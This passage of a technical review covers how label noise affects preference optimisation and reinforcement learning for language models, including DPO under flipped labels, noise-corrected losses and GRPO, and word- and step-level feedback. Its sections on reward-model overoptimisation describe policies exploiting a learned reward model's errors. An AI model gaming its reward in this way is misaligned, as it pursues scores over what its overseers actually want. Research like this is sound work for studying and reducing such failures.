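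The models still beat their starting versions at 45% noise. At 50% noise the labels are random, which makes this run a control that many studies lack. Its win rate fell below 50%, so random labels made these models worse, and the gains at lower noise rates must have come from information in the labels.

Gao and colleagues also tried common remedies. Raising $\beta$ did not reduce the damage and sometimes increased it. More *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation, clearly made results worse. Removing pairs whose two responses had similar quality helped against stochastic and Gaussian noise, even when it discarded more than half of the data. It did not help against random noise, which affects clear and close pairs equally. The filter also used the perfect judge to decide which pairs were close, and anyone with such a judge would not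 need the noisy labels.

### How separation protects against flips

A flip rate that is harmless on one dataset can be ruinous on another. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) attribute part of this difference to how clearly the model's internal representations separate the cases it has to distinguish.

In their theoretical model, a language model reads a statement and has to prefer one of two one-word answers. The network represents each statement as a vector. Statements that call for one answer cluster around one direction, and those that call for the other cluster around another. A number $\gamma$ (unrelated to the noise setting above) measures how tight the clusters are. After a limited amount of training on $N$ labels, the model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly as long as the flip rate $\epsilon$ satisfies

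$$\epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

provided that the two directions are far enough apart. Tighter clusters and more labels therefore bring the tolerable flip rate closer to 50%. When the clusters are loose, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\epsilon)^2)$, ignoring logarithms. Relative to clean labels, that is 25 times as many at 40% flips and 100 times as many at 45%.

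Im and Li then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours. The distance between the average vectors was 18.3 for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy began to fall at a lower flip rate for the second behaviour, whose vectors were closer together, and then fell steadily. For both behaviours, the distance was smaller in a smaller Llama model, which lost accuracy at lower flip rates, and larger in a version already trained to follow instructions, which kept its accuracy up to the highest flip rates.

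These results measure how many held-out pairs a model ranks correctly, not how well it writes. They still suggest that policies may have difficulty learning from ratings of their own outputs. Two translations that differ by one word probably have similar representations, so the model would need many more labels to learn which is better.

### Flips that depend on the text

Im and Li expect their result to hold when each label has its own chance of being wrong, with an average of $\epsilon$, because their proof only has to bound the number of flipped labels. That assumption is safe if the flips are scattered among all kinds of text, but if they are concentrated in one kind, most of its labels may be wrong even though the average is low.

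Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested such flips in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They scored each pair using the lengths of its responses, how improbable the responses were under the model, and how much higher the model rated one than the other. They then flipped the label of every pair whose score exceeded a threshold, setting the scoring formula so that 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels were flipped. Because a pair's features determined whether its label was wrong, collecting the same label again would not have corrected it.

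Pythia-1B, a small language model, was trained with DPO on HH_Golden, a dialogue dataset with a large gap between preferred and rejected responses. With clean labels, the model ranked 98.9% of clean test pairs correctly. With 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels flipped, its accuracy on clean test pairs fell to 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6%, close to the share of labels left intact. The most likely explanation is that the model learned the corruption as a rule and applied it to new pairs. Random flips at these rates should have reduced accuracy much less for a model trained on such clearly separated pairs.

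The quality of the text it generated fell even more. DPO's win rate dropped from 87.0% with clean labels to 34.05% with 10% of labels flipped. The model still ranked more than nine pairs in ten correctly, so accuracy on pairs is a poor substitute for reading what a model writes. Xu and colleagues link the drop to overfitting, which they find worst when preferred and rejected responses come from different distributions.

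The collapse did not occur on every dataset. On UltraFeedback, a broader set of comparisons, DPO's win rate fell from 67.0% to 56.35% with 20% of labels flipped, then rose to 64.7% with 30% flipped. The additional wrong labels are very unlikely to have improved the model, so single win rates in these experiments should be treated with some caution.

Noise that depends on the text is not always this damaging. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared uniform flips with flips concentrated in close pairs, at equal average rates. They trained Qwen-3-1.7B on Anthropic's HH dialogue data. At a flip rate of 20%, DPO's win rate was 68.2% with uniform flips and 68.7% with concentrated flips. At 40%, the win rates were 58.2% and 56.4%. These small differences agree with the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that different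 kinds of noise do similar harm.

The two sets of experiments are consistent with each other if what matters is what the model can learn from the errors. When people confuse responses of similar quality, their mistakes point in no consistent direction, but when they misjudge a recognisable kind of text, the mistakes form a pattern that training reproduces. A flip rate alone does not distinguish these two kinds of error. In whole-output ratings, the first kind comes from ordinary disagreement about middling texts and the second from a shared preference for length.

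### Losses that allow for flips

Both Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues changed the training loss to allow for wrong labels, and their formulas are nearly the same. Let $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ be the model's probability that the labelled response really is better, and $\epsilon$ the chance that the label is wrong. The probability of seeing this label is then $(1-\epsilon)p + \epsilon(1-p)$, and the corrected loss is

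$$-\log\big[(1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p)\big]$$

Wang and colleagues use one value $\eta$ for all pairs. They write the loss as $-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}$ with $a = \eta/(1-\eta)$, which differs from the formula above only by a constant. In FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues let $\epsilon$ vary from pair to pair and train a small formula to predict it.

The correction mostly changes how much weight training gives to labels that contradict the model. Suppose the model strongly favours the rejected response, with $\Delta = -3$. Standard DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.95 out of a possible 1, and the weight increases as the model's preference for the rejected response grows. With $a = 0.8$, and after rescaling to the same maximum, the corrected loss gives the pair a weight of about 0.20. The corrected loss gives the most weight to pairs where the model has no strong preference.

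This helps if the model's predictions are usually right when they differ strongly from the labels. If the model has already become confident in a wrong rule, the corrected loss also gives less weight to the correct labels that could correct that rule.

The same difficulty affects FA-DPO more directly. If raters choose the second response in most long pairs, the labels alone aren't enough to tell whether they really prefer it or are making errors on long pairs. Xu and colleagues therefore train the policy briefly before fitting the error formula, assuming that networks learn general patterns before they memorise mistakes. With 20% of labels flipped on HH_Golden, skipping this warm-up reduced accuracy on pairs from 97–99% to 77–85%.

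With the warm-up, FA-DPO ranked at least 98% of HH_Golden pairs correctly at every flip rate, and its win rate stayed between 78.6% and 88.9%. On UltraFeedback with 20% flips, it raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 45.75% to 61.35%. However, the test favored FA-DPO because the flips came from a formula of the same type as its own, which included the length features that FA-DPO used to predict them. Real errors may depend on features that FA-DPO does not include.

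A single fixed value is simpler to use, and Wang and colleagues prove that it need not be exact. If the assumed flip rate is at least as high as the true one and below 50%, the ideal solution still favours the right response in every pair. They suggest $a = 0.8$, which corresponds to an assumed rate of 44%. But their theory assumes that every pair has one certain answer. If people honestly split 70 to 30, a loss with an assumed flip rate of 44% treats the minority's choices as errors and pushes the model towards certainty, so the information about how much better one response is gets lost.

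With 40% of the labels in the HH data flipped, DPO won 62.0% of comparisons with the starting model and the corrected version won 71.0%, according to GPT-5. Three human judges gave 62.6% and 67.6%, a gap about half as large. These figures come from only 100 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of almost 5 points. On 1,000 prompts judged by GPT-5, the gap was wider, with DPO winning 58.2% and the corrected version 73.0%. The rescaled version of the corrected loss beat DPO by about 6 points with both kinds of judge on the 100 prompts, winning 68.0% according to GPT-5 and 69.0% according to people.

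The correction worked less well when the flipped labels were concentrated in close pairs. At a flip rate of 20%, corrected DPO had a win rate of 81.2% with uniform flips and 77.9% with concentrated ones. At 40%, the win rates were 73.0% and 68.0%. It still did much better than standard DPO. The proof covers uneven flips only if the assumed flip rate is at least as high as the rate for the pair most likely to be flipped, so it does not apply when some kinds of text have mostly wrong labels.

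Wang and colleagues also applied the loss to reward models. They generated 20 responses to each prompt with the starting model, used the reward model to choose one, and compared that choice with the starting model's default response. For Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries with 40% of labels flipped, the standard reward model's choices beat the default response 69.1% of the time, and the corrected reward model's choices beat it 77.5% of the time.

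The corrected loss probably helps because the reward model memorises fewer wrong labels, not because it restores the size of the differences between scores, as the name "unbiased" may suggest. With uniform flips and unlimited data, a standard reward model would give the better response in a clear pair a probability of 0.6 instead of 1 of being preferred, but would still score it higher. Choosing the best of 20 depends only on the order of the scores.

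### Correcting flipped rewards in GRPO

When rewards are either right or wrong, a program can correct them before the policy update. *Noise-corrected GRPO* does this in four steps and tests the method on grade-school mathematics, using the reward model AceMath-7B-RM in place of an answer key.

To estimate the flip rates, the researchers first take a sample of questions with known answers, corrupt half of the correct answers, and count the reward model's mistakes. AceMath accepted 2.0% of wrong answers ($f_0 = 0.020$) and rejected 39.2% of right ones ($f_1 = 0.392$), so $c = 1 - f_0 - f_1 = 0.588$.

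During training, the policy generates several answers to each question, and the reward model scores each one. A positive score becomes 1 and a negative score becomes 0.

The program then replaces each reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f_0}{c}$$

The correction makes the reward right on average, although no single value is right. It changes a reward of 1 to about 1.67 and a reward of 0 to about −0.03. A right answer gets 1.67 in 60.8% of cases and −0.03 otherwise, which averages 1. A wrong answer gets 1.67 in 2% of cases and −0.03 otherwise, which averages 0.

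Finally, the program subtracts the group's average corrected reward and updates the policy. The average update equals the one clean rewards would have given, provided the flips are random and the estimated rates are right.

This version uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO divides by it, which cancels the correction, because scaling the rewards scales their standard deviation by the same factor. The researchers therefore estimate the variance of the clean rewards by subtracting the variance that flips add from the variance of the corrected rewards. In a test with Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy was 78.4% with clean rewards and 75.7% with flipped ones. Correcting only the rewards gave 75.4%, and correcting the division as well gave 77.9%. In a small group, the estimated variance can be negative, so a practical version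 needs a lower limit.

The researchers also flipped clean rewards at known rates. The table gives accuracy after training with Dr. GRPO.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | $c$ | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
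| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

In the equation of Rad and colleagues, bad answers die out whenever $c$ is positive, yet flips lowered the final accuracy here. Their equation has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back toward the starting model. Flips weaken the pull of the reward, so training settles closer to the starting model, at a less accurate policy.

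The correction restores the balance but adds no information. Subtracting the group average already removes $f_0$, so only the division by $c$ has an effect. When all questions share one pair of flip rates, as in these experiments, this division multiplies every reward-based update by the same number, about 1.7 for AceMath, and so increases the noise as much as the signal. With an optimiser such as Adam, which largely ignores the overall size of the updates, weakening the drift penalty by that factor would have much the same effect.

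This may explain why the corrected Llama runs with light noise beat the run with clean rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, which discourages overfitting. Perhaps the original penalty was too strong for Llama, and the correction happened to weaken it. A clean run with a weaker penalty could test this.

A wrong estimate of the flip rates also changes only the size of the updates, unless the estimated and true values of $c$ have opposite signs, which reverses the direction. If the true $c$ is 0.5, an estimate of 0.7 makes the reward-based part about 0.71 times as large as it should be, and an estimate of 0.3 makes it about 1.67 times as large.

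Errors that differ between questions are harder to fix. If $c$ is 0.9 for easy questions and 0.3 for hard ones, a single correction leaves the easy questions with three times the influence per unit of true reward. The researchers leave separate rates for different kinds of question to future work, but these would still not correct a reward model that favours a particular style of wrong answer.

Results with real reward models suggest that such patterns matter. The correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2% with AceMath and from 64.0% to 68.5% with a second reward model. The second model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of right ones, so its $c$ was only 0.46. If the errors were random flips, training with AceMath should have worked better, yet without correction both policies learned less from it. The error rates came from prepared answers, which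 may differ from what the policies wrote. AceMath's mistakes may also have formed patterns that affected training more than their number suggests.

### How a reward model changes the errors

A reward model can average out some of the random error in ratings, but a large network can also memorise individual ratings. Suppose three similar translations get ratings of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the 0.9 is too high by chance. If the reward model memorises that rating, it gives the translation 0.9 every time, whereas another human rater would probably have given less. The random error becomes consistent, and the policy gradient moves the policy towards the overrated translation.

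Even without memorisation, choosing texts by predicted score favours texts whose scores are too high. For example, if the true quality of a policy's responses and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of 20 responses will score about 0.26 above the mean on average. Its true quality will be only about 0.13 above the mean, and the rest of the apparent gain is error.

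In this example, true quality still rises with the number of responses to choose from, but more slowly than the predicted score. It falls only if the errors grow faster than the quality among the highest-scoring texts. This can happen when the policy produces texts unlike any that people rated for the reward model's training. Researchers call the resulting decline *overoptimisation*.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimising a policy too far against a learned reward model. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

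They described the decline by the distance $d$ between the new policy and the starting one, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the new policy's outputs). The gain in gold score followed

$$d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{for best-of-}n, \qquad d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad\text{for reinforcement learning}$$

where best-of-$n$ means choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early.

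Choosing the best of 20 responses gives a $d$ of only about 1.4, since the divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The best-of-20 tests by Wang and colleagues therefore measure a reward model's quality under fairly mild optimisation, and stronger optimisation could expose errors that these tests miss.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found overoptimisation without flipping any of the gold model's labels. It doesn't require noisy raters, because a reward model trained on limited data makes enough errors of its own. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up with 25% of the labels flipped. They trained several reward models and scored each response by either the lowest of the models' scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. This nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-$n$ selection, with or without flips,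 and reduced it in reinforcement learning. The models disagree where each has made its own errors, so the policy gains less from exploiting any one of them, but this method wouldn't remove a bias that all the raters share.

Wang and colleagues also tested how label noise in a reward model's training data affects reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen-3-1.7B with GRPO on HH prompts, using reward models trained on either the original labels or labels with extra flips.

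| Extra flipped labels | Win rate with standard reward model | Win rate with corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0 | 60.3 |
| 20% | 54.0 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 48.5 | 56.5 |

With the standard reward model, 20% extra flips lowered the win rate by only one point, but 40% left the policy slightly worse than its starting model. The corrected reward model made fewer errors, and most of them did not reach the policy. GRPO compared two responses per prompt in these runs, and with only two, its usual division by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between their scores. The policy therefore learned only which response the reward model ranked higher, so the corrected model's advantage must again have come from better rankings. The reported win rates are for the finished policies, so they can't show whether the policy trained at 40% flips improved at first and then declined through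 overoptimisation.

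## Rating the whole text compared with feedback on its parts

Random errors in feedback slow training, but asking people for more detail can help make up for them. Instead of scoring a whole text, a rater can mark a wrong word, flag a false sentence or check one step of a calculation. Models trained on this partial-output feedback often do better than models trained on whole-output ratings. But many comparisons change both how much text each judgment covers and how accurate it is. For example, a mark that a program computes from a reference translation covers less text and is more accurate than a hurried user's star rating, so a better result from training on marks doesn't show which difference mattered.

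Six studies provide most of the evidence. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) computed a reward for every word of a translation from a reference translation. *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov, 2018) simulated users who highlight the correct parts of a translation, both with and without highlighting errors. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) used real people's markings of wrong words. For longer texts, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used crowdworkers' markings of faulty passages in answers to factual questions. In mathematics, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman,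 Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used human judgments of individual solution steps.

| | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole output** | Nguyen and colleagues: undistorted BLEU. Petrushkov and colleagues: sentence scores from a reference. Lightman and colleagues: a large model's verdicts on whole solutions | Nguyen and colleagues: distorted BLEU. Wu and colleagues: human preferences. Uesato and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues: final-answer checks |
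| **Parts** | Bahdanau and colleagues: a reward for each word. Petrushkov and colleagues: exact marks. Lightman and colleagues: a large model's verdicts on steps | Petrushkov and colleagues: marks with errors. Kreutzer and colleagues: human marks. Wu and colleagues: human marks on spans. Uesato and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues: human step labels |

Final-answer checks could go in either column. They are exact about the answer, but they also pass solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning, so they are noisy ratings of the solution. The large model's verdicts are consistent but not free of error. Comparing methods within a column isolates the effect of feedback on parts, and comparing them within a row isolates the effect of noise. Comparing methods that differ in both row and column mixes the two effects.

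### Credit for one wrong word

If a translation's true quality is the share of its words that are correct, a 20-word translation with one wrong word has a quality of 0.95. If the policy gets each word right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the baseline is 0.8. The multiplier $R - b$ is then +0.15 for all 20 words, so training makes the wrong word more probable along with the 19 correct ones. If a rater marks the wrong word instead of scoring the whole translation, training can lower that word's probability and raise the probability of the others.

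Researchers call the problem of working out which words earned a score *credit assignment*. Let $q_t$ be the contribution of word $t$ to the quality, $\bar q_t$ its expected value and $\varepsilon$ the rater's error. With a whole-output rating, the multiplier for word $t$ is

$$R - b = (q_t - \bar q_t) + \sum_{s \ne t} (q_s - \bar q_s) + \varepsilon$$

Only the first term is about word $t$. Apart from a change of scale, a mark on the word gives $(q_t - \bar q_t) + \varepsilon_t$. Marking the word removes the variation from the other 19 words but leaves $\varepsilon_t$, the rater's error about word $t$.

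In the example, one word changes the score by 0.05, while variation in the other 19 words gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.09. Even with perfectly accurate scores, training therefore raises the probability of a wrong word 24% of the times the policy produces one. If the rater's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the figure is about 43%. If the rater instead judges each word separately and errs in 10% of cases, it is 10%.

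Marks on individual words can be quite unreliable and still be more useful than ratings of the whole text. Suppose a learner needs the average feedback for a correct word and a wrong one to differ by two standard errors. That takes about 24 ratings for each word if the ratings are accurate, or about 150 with the rater's noise. It takes only 10 or 11 marks for each word, even if 30% of the marks are wrong. Neither marks nor ratings remove a bias that raters share, such as mistaking a correct technical term for an error.

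Words in real sentences also depend on each other. After "Heavy thunderstorm over the main", "city" is almost the only sensible next word, yet a rater may mark only "main" or only "city". A method that gives each word only its own mark ignores how a word can make later words worse. Reinforcement learning can account for this by crediting each word with its own reward plus all later rewards, but this brings back the variation from the later words.

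### A reward at every word

When a reference translation is available, a program can compute feedback on parts without any rater error. Bahdanau and colleagues scored every unfinished beginning of a translation with a smoothed version of BLEU. The reward for word $t$ is the change in score when the policy adds it:

$$r_t = R(\hat y_{1 \ldots t}) - R(\hat y_{1 \ldots t-1})$$

If "Heavy thunderstorm over the" scored 0.60 and adding "main" lowered the score to 0.55, "main" would get a reward of −0.05. The rewards add up to the score of the finished translation, so changing their timing doesn't change the best policy.

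The critic in this method predicts the total future reward for each word that could come next. It reads the reference translation as well, which is possible because the policy needs the critic only during training. The policy's update covers the whole vocabulary:

$$\sum_{t} \sum_{a} \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a \mid \hat y_{<t}, x)\; Q(a; \hat y_{<t})$$

where $Q$ is the critic's prediction for candidate word $a$. This differs from bandit feedback, since the policy also learns about words it did not choose.

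The critic learns by *temporal-difference learning*. For each sampled word, a slowly updated copy of the critic predicts values for the possible next words. The critic's target is the sampled word's reward plus the average of those predictions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. A reward at every word gives each prediction immediate feedback, whereas a single reward at the end has to propagate back through the sentence one word at a time.

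Delaying the whole reward until the end of the output lowered the best validation score from 23.16 to 22.61 BLEU. Nguyen and colleagues cite this decline when explaining why the same kind of critic failed in their bandit experiments, where it had neither references nor a reward at every word. But a loss of about half a point is too small to explain the failure by itself. In the delayed run, the critic could still compare each word with the reference, and none of the reported runs removed it. Removing temporal-difference learning lowered the score far more, to 16.36.

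Even with exact feedback on every word, replacing the rewards with the critic's predictions did not always work best. On a German-to-English task, ordinary training reached 19.33 BLEU, the full actor-critic method reached 21.66, and using the critic only as a baseline reached 22.24. On a much larger English-to-French task, where both critic methods also included some ordinary training, the full actor-critic method scored higher than the baseline version, 30.85 to 29.83.

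### Marks on translations

People can't score every word of a translation, but they can highlight the part that is right. Petrushkov and colleagues at eBay simulated this on general news and on eBay's own English-to-Spanish shopping texts. They trained a system on text from other domains, had it translate text from the new domain, and continued training on those translations. They weighted each word's log-probability by 1 if the simulated user had marked the word as correct and by 0 otherwise. The table gives BLEU scores.

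| Feedback | German to English | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| Own translations, no feedback | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Best whole-sentence score | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Marked chunks | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| Marked chunks, 10% of marks wrong | 32.0 | 38.1 |
| Marked chunks, 25% of marks wrong | 31.5 | 37.2 |
| Marked chunks, 50% of marks wrong | 30.9 | 35.6 |

The control run, which used no feedback, produced a large share of the gains. Whole-sentence scores added 0.2 and 0.6 points over the control, while marked chunks added 0.9 and 3.2, about five times as much.

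The set-up probably exaggerates this advantage. The program marked the longest stretch of words that a translation shared with the reference, so the marks revealed part of the reference. The whole-sentence scores had no baseline, so they never pushed the policy away from a bad translation. A better learning method might have made more use of them.

The runs with errors compare noisy marks with accurate whole-sentence scores. When a quarter of the marks were on wrong words, the advantage of using marks disappeared for German, but one point of it remained for Spanish. Leaving a quarter of the correct words unmarked did much less harm, lowering results by at most 0.1 points. This is because training ignores an unmarked word, whereas a wrong word marked as correct teaches the system to repeat a mistake.

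Marking correct phrases helps partly because those phrases are useful in other sentences. The German word "vorüber" ("over") appeared with that meaning nine times in the feedback data, and the starting system had translated it correctly three times. After training on the marked phrases, the system translated "Die Krise ist vorüber" as "The crisis is over", while the system trained without feedback produced "The crisis is above all".

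Kreutzer and colleagues say they were the first to study learning from error marks made by people, although others had derived word-level rewards from shoppers' search queries. Their ten annotators, mostly translation students, marked or corrected English-to-German translations of TED talks. Training on about 1,000 marked sentences, with a weight of −0.5 for each word marked as wrong and 0.5 for the rest, raised the test score from 23.9 to 24.6 BLEU. Training on about 1,000 corrected sentences gave the same score, while random marks gave 24.1. Three bilingual raters judged the translations from the system trained on marks better than the original system's in 43.0% of cases and worse in 36.4%.

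The researchers then replaced the marks in each sentence with a single weight, based on the share of words marked, and applied it to every word. This scored 24.5 BLEU, 0.1 less than using the marks themselves, so knowing where the errors were seems to have added very little. But the comparison lacks a run in which every word gets the same positive weight. In the eBay experiments, that kind of training produced gains of 0.8 and 2.9 points without any feedback. Some of the apparent benefit of whole-sentence judgments may therefore come from self-training. With only 1,000 sentences and a gain of 0.7 points, the experiment also had little power to distinguish between the methods.

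Human error marks can help without training. In the pilot study *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), a language model asked to correct its own translations classified them as correct and left the errors unchanged. When the prompt included the marks, the model made twice as many edits to the marked words, and human evaluators judged nearly 70% of these edits correct.

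### Marked spans in longer texts

A rating of a long text covers more parts, so credit assignment should be harder and partial feedback more useful. Wu and colleagues first tested this on toxic language, with every reward coming from an automatic toxicity detector. In one run, the policy got a single reward for the finished text, while in the other, each sentence got a reward equal to the change in toxicity it caused, which is how Bahdanau and colleagues constructed their word rewards.

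The highest toxicity score in each set of four texts averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with whole-text rewards and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. Since both rewards came from the same detector and added up to equivalent totals, the comparison mostly isolates the effect of scoring sentences instead of whole texts. After tuning, the sentence-reward run had a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may account for some of the drop in toxicity. The weaker penalty wouldn't explain why the run also produced more fluent text, as measured by another language model.

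Their second experiment used human feedback on answers to factual questions. Crowdworkers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages and false or unsupported claims, and judged whether each answer was complete. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. For comparison, they trained a fourth reward model on the same workers' choices between pairs of answers.

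Human evaluators judged the policy trained on marked errors better overall in 61 of 200 cases (30.5%) and worse in 49 (24.5%), with the rest ties. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The results for completeness were clearer, with 39 wins and 19 losses. The evaluators also found fewer false claims and fewer irrelevant passages in its answers.

The whole-answer feedback in this comparison was also much noisier than the feedback on parts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging parts. The reward model trained on preferences chose the right answer in only 57.2% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The completeness model also judged whole answers, but on a single criterion, and it was right in 70.9% of pairs. Asking a more specific question about the whole text may therefore provide some of the benefit usually credited to feedback on parts.

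In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark what they liked and disliked in a response and to explain why. The model rewrote the disliked spans from left to right, and each pair of successive versions became a training comparison. The two versions differ mainly in one span, so the preference can be attributed largely to it. Training on these comparisons worked better than training on ordinary choices between two responses, but the annotators' explanations also supplied information that a plain choice lacks.

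### Steps of a solution

In mathematics, researchers call feedback on steps *process supervision* and feedback on the final result *outcome supervision*. Uesato and colleagues compared the two on grade-school word problems with a 70-billion-parameter language model. The choice made little difference to the share of wrong final answers, which was 23.5% after reinforcement learning on final answers and 22.3% after training on complete solutions written by people. Using reward models to select answers reduced these figures to 16.6% and 14.8%.

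The reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% contained a faulty step when the policy had trained directly on final-answer checks, compared with 3.8% when it had trained with human feedback on steps. The policy trained on final answers had learned as readily from solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step as from sound ones, since both got the same reward.

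Training the policy against a reward model instead of the raw checks reduced faulty reasoning to 5.5%, even though the reward model had learned only from final answers. Its predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. It was trained on 96 solutions to each problem, so it could probably learn which steps tend to appear in successful ones. Assigning credit statistically like this needs far more scores per input than people usually supply.

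On harder competition problems, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels. They collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions and trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct. On recent science and mathematics exams, the solutions it picked from 100 candidates were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. But the two models were trained on different solutions, so the gap can't be attributed to step labels alone.

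To separate them, the researchers used their large step-level reward model to label solutions, then trained smaller reward models on the same solutions with one of three kinds of feedback: the large model's labels for each step, its labels for whole solutions, or final-answer checks. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, and the large model's whole-solution labels worked noticeably better than final-answer checks. Since the same model produced the step and whole-solution labels, the gap between them shows the value of locating the error. The gap between whole-solution labels and final-answer checks shows the harm from noise, since final-answer checks pass solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

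This is the best evidence in the table that feedback on parts of an output helps in itself, but it concerns reward models that choose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the policy with reinforcement learning. It is also unknown how far the findings apply outside mathematics, according to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*.

Recent work on step rewards in reinforcement learning is more mixed. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that one team found a step-level reward model good at choosing the best of several responses but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that final-answer checks are sparse but reliable when the checker is sound, while learned step rewards are denser but can be biased, and a policy can exploit their errors. The choice is then between clean feedback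 on the whole output and noisy feedback on its parts, and the credit-assignment argument does not guarantee that the second will work better.

Researchers have also tried to get step labels without human annotators. One method is to complete a solution many times from a given step and count how often it ends in the right answer. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatic labels can still be worse than those from people or language models, though keeping only labels on which several sources agree makes them more reliable. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model judges each step and then the whole solution, but training rewards it only for judging the whole solution correctly. If that depends on judging the steps well, the step judgments should improve too.

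### Time, agreement and faults without a location

Giving feedback on parts of a text takes much less effort than rewriting it. Kreutzer and colleagues found that correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors. Marking reduced clicks and keystrokes per character by more, a factor of 20, but this is still short of the "several orders of magnitude" reduction in effort that they claimed. They did not time plain ratings of whole sentences, which would probably be faster still.

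Wu and colleagues report that marking the errors in one answer to a question took about six minutes, as did comparing four answers in all six pairings. Marking was therefore about four times as slow per answer. It adds the least time when a careful rater has to look for errors anyway. Without an answer key, deciding whether a mathematical solution is right means searching for its first mistake, so recording where that mistake occurs takes little extra work. This is one reason Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first incorrect step.

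People often disagree about where an error lies. In the translation study, chance-corrected agreement between annotators was 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections. When the same person annotated a sentence twice, agreement was 0.52 for marks and 0.82 for corrections. These figures compare only how much of each sentence people marked or changed, so agreement on the exact words could be lower.

Labels can be more reliable when they apply to larger parts of a text. In a study by Wu and colleagues, crowdworkers rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but they agreed on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent in 83% of cases, and on whether a sentence contained a false or unsupported claim in 92%. Roughly half of the sub-sentences contained an error, so random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement on the sub-sentence labels. The researchers therefore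 assigned rewards to sub-sentences and sentences instead of the marked words, which made the labels more reliable but the credit less precise.

Raters disagree even about steps in grade-school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their annotations because of unreliable annotators or ambiguous problems. The 12.4% they report for faulty reasoning is an average over raters. It would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error, and 22.8% if one was enough. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that in many fields even defining a correct intermediate step is hard.

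Some faults do not belong to any particular word. The translation annotators could not mark a missing word or wrong word order, and they asked for a way to do so. In the question-answering data, 75% of answers lacked relevant information, which annotators also cannot mark on any word in the answer. Wu and colleagues therefore kept one reward for the whole answer alongside those for its parts.

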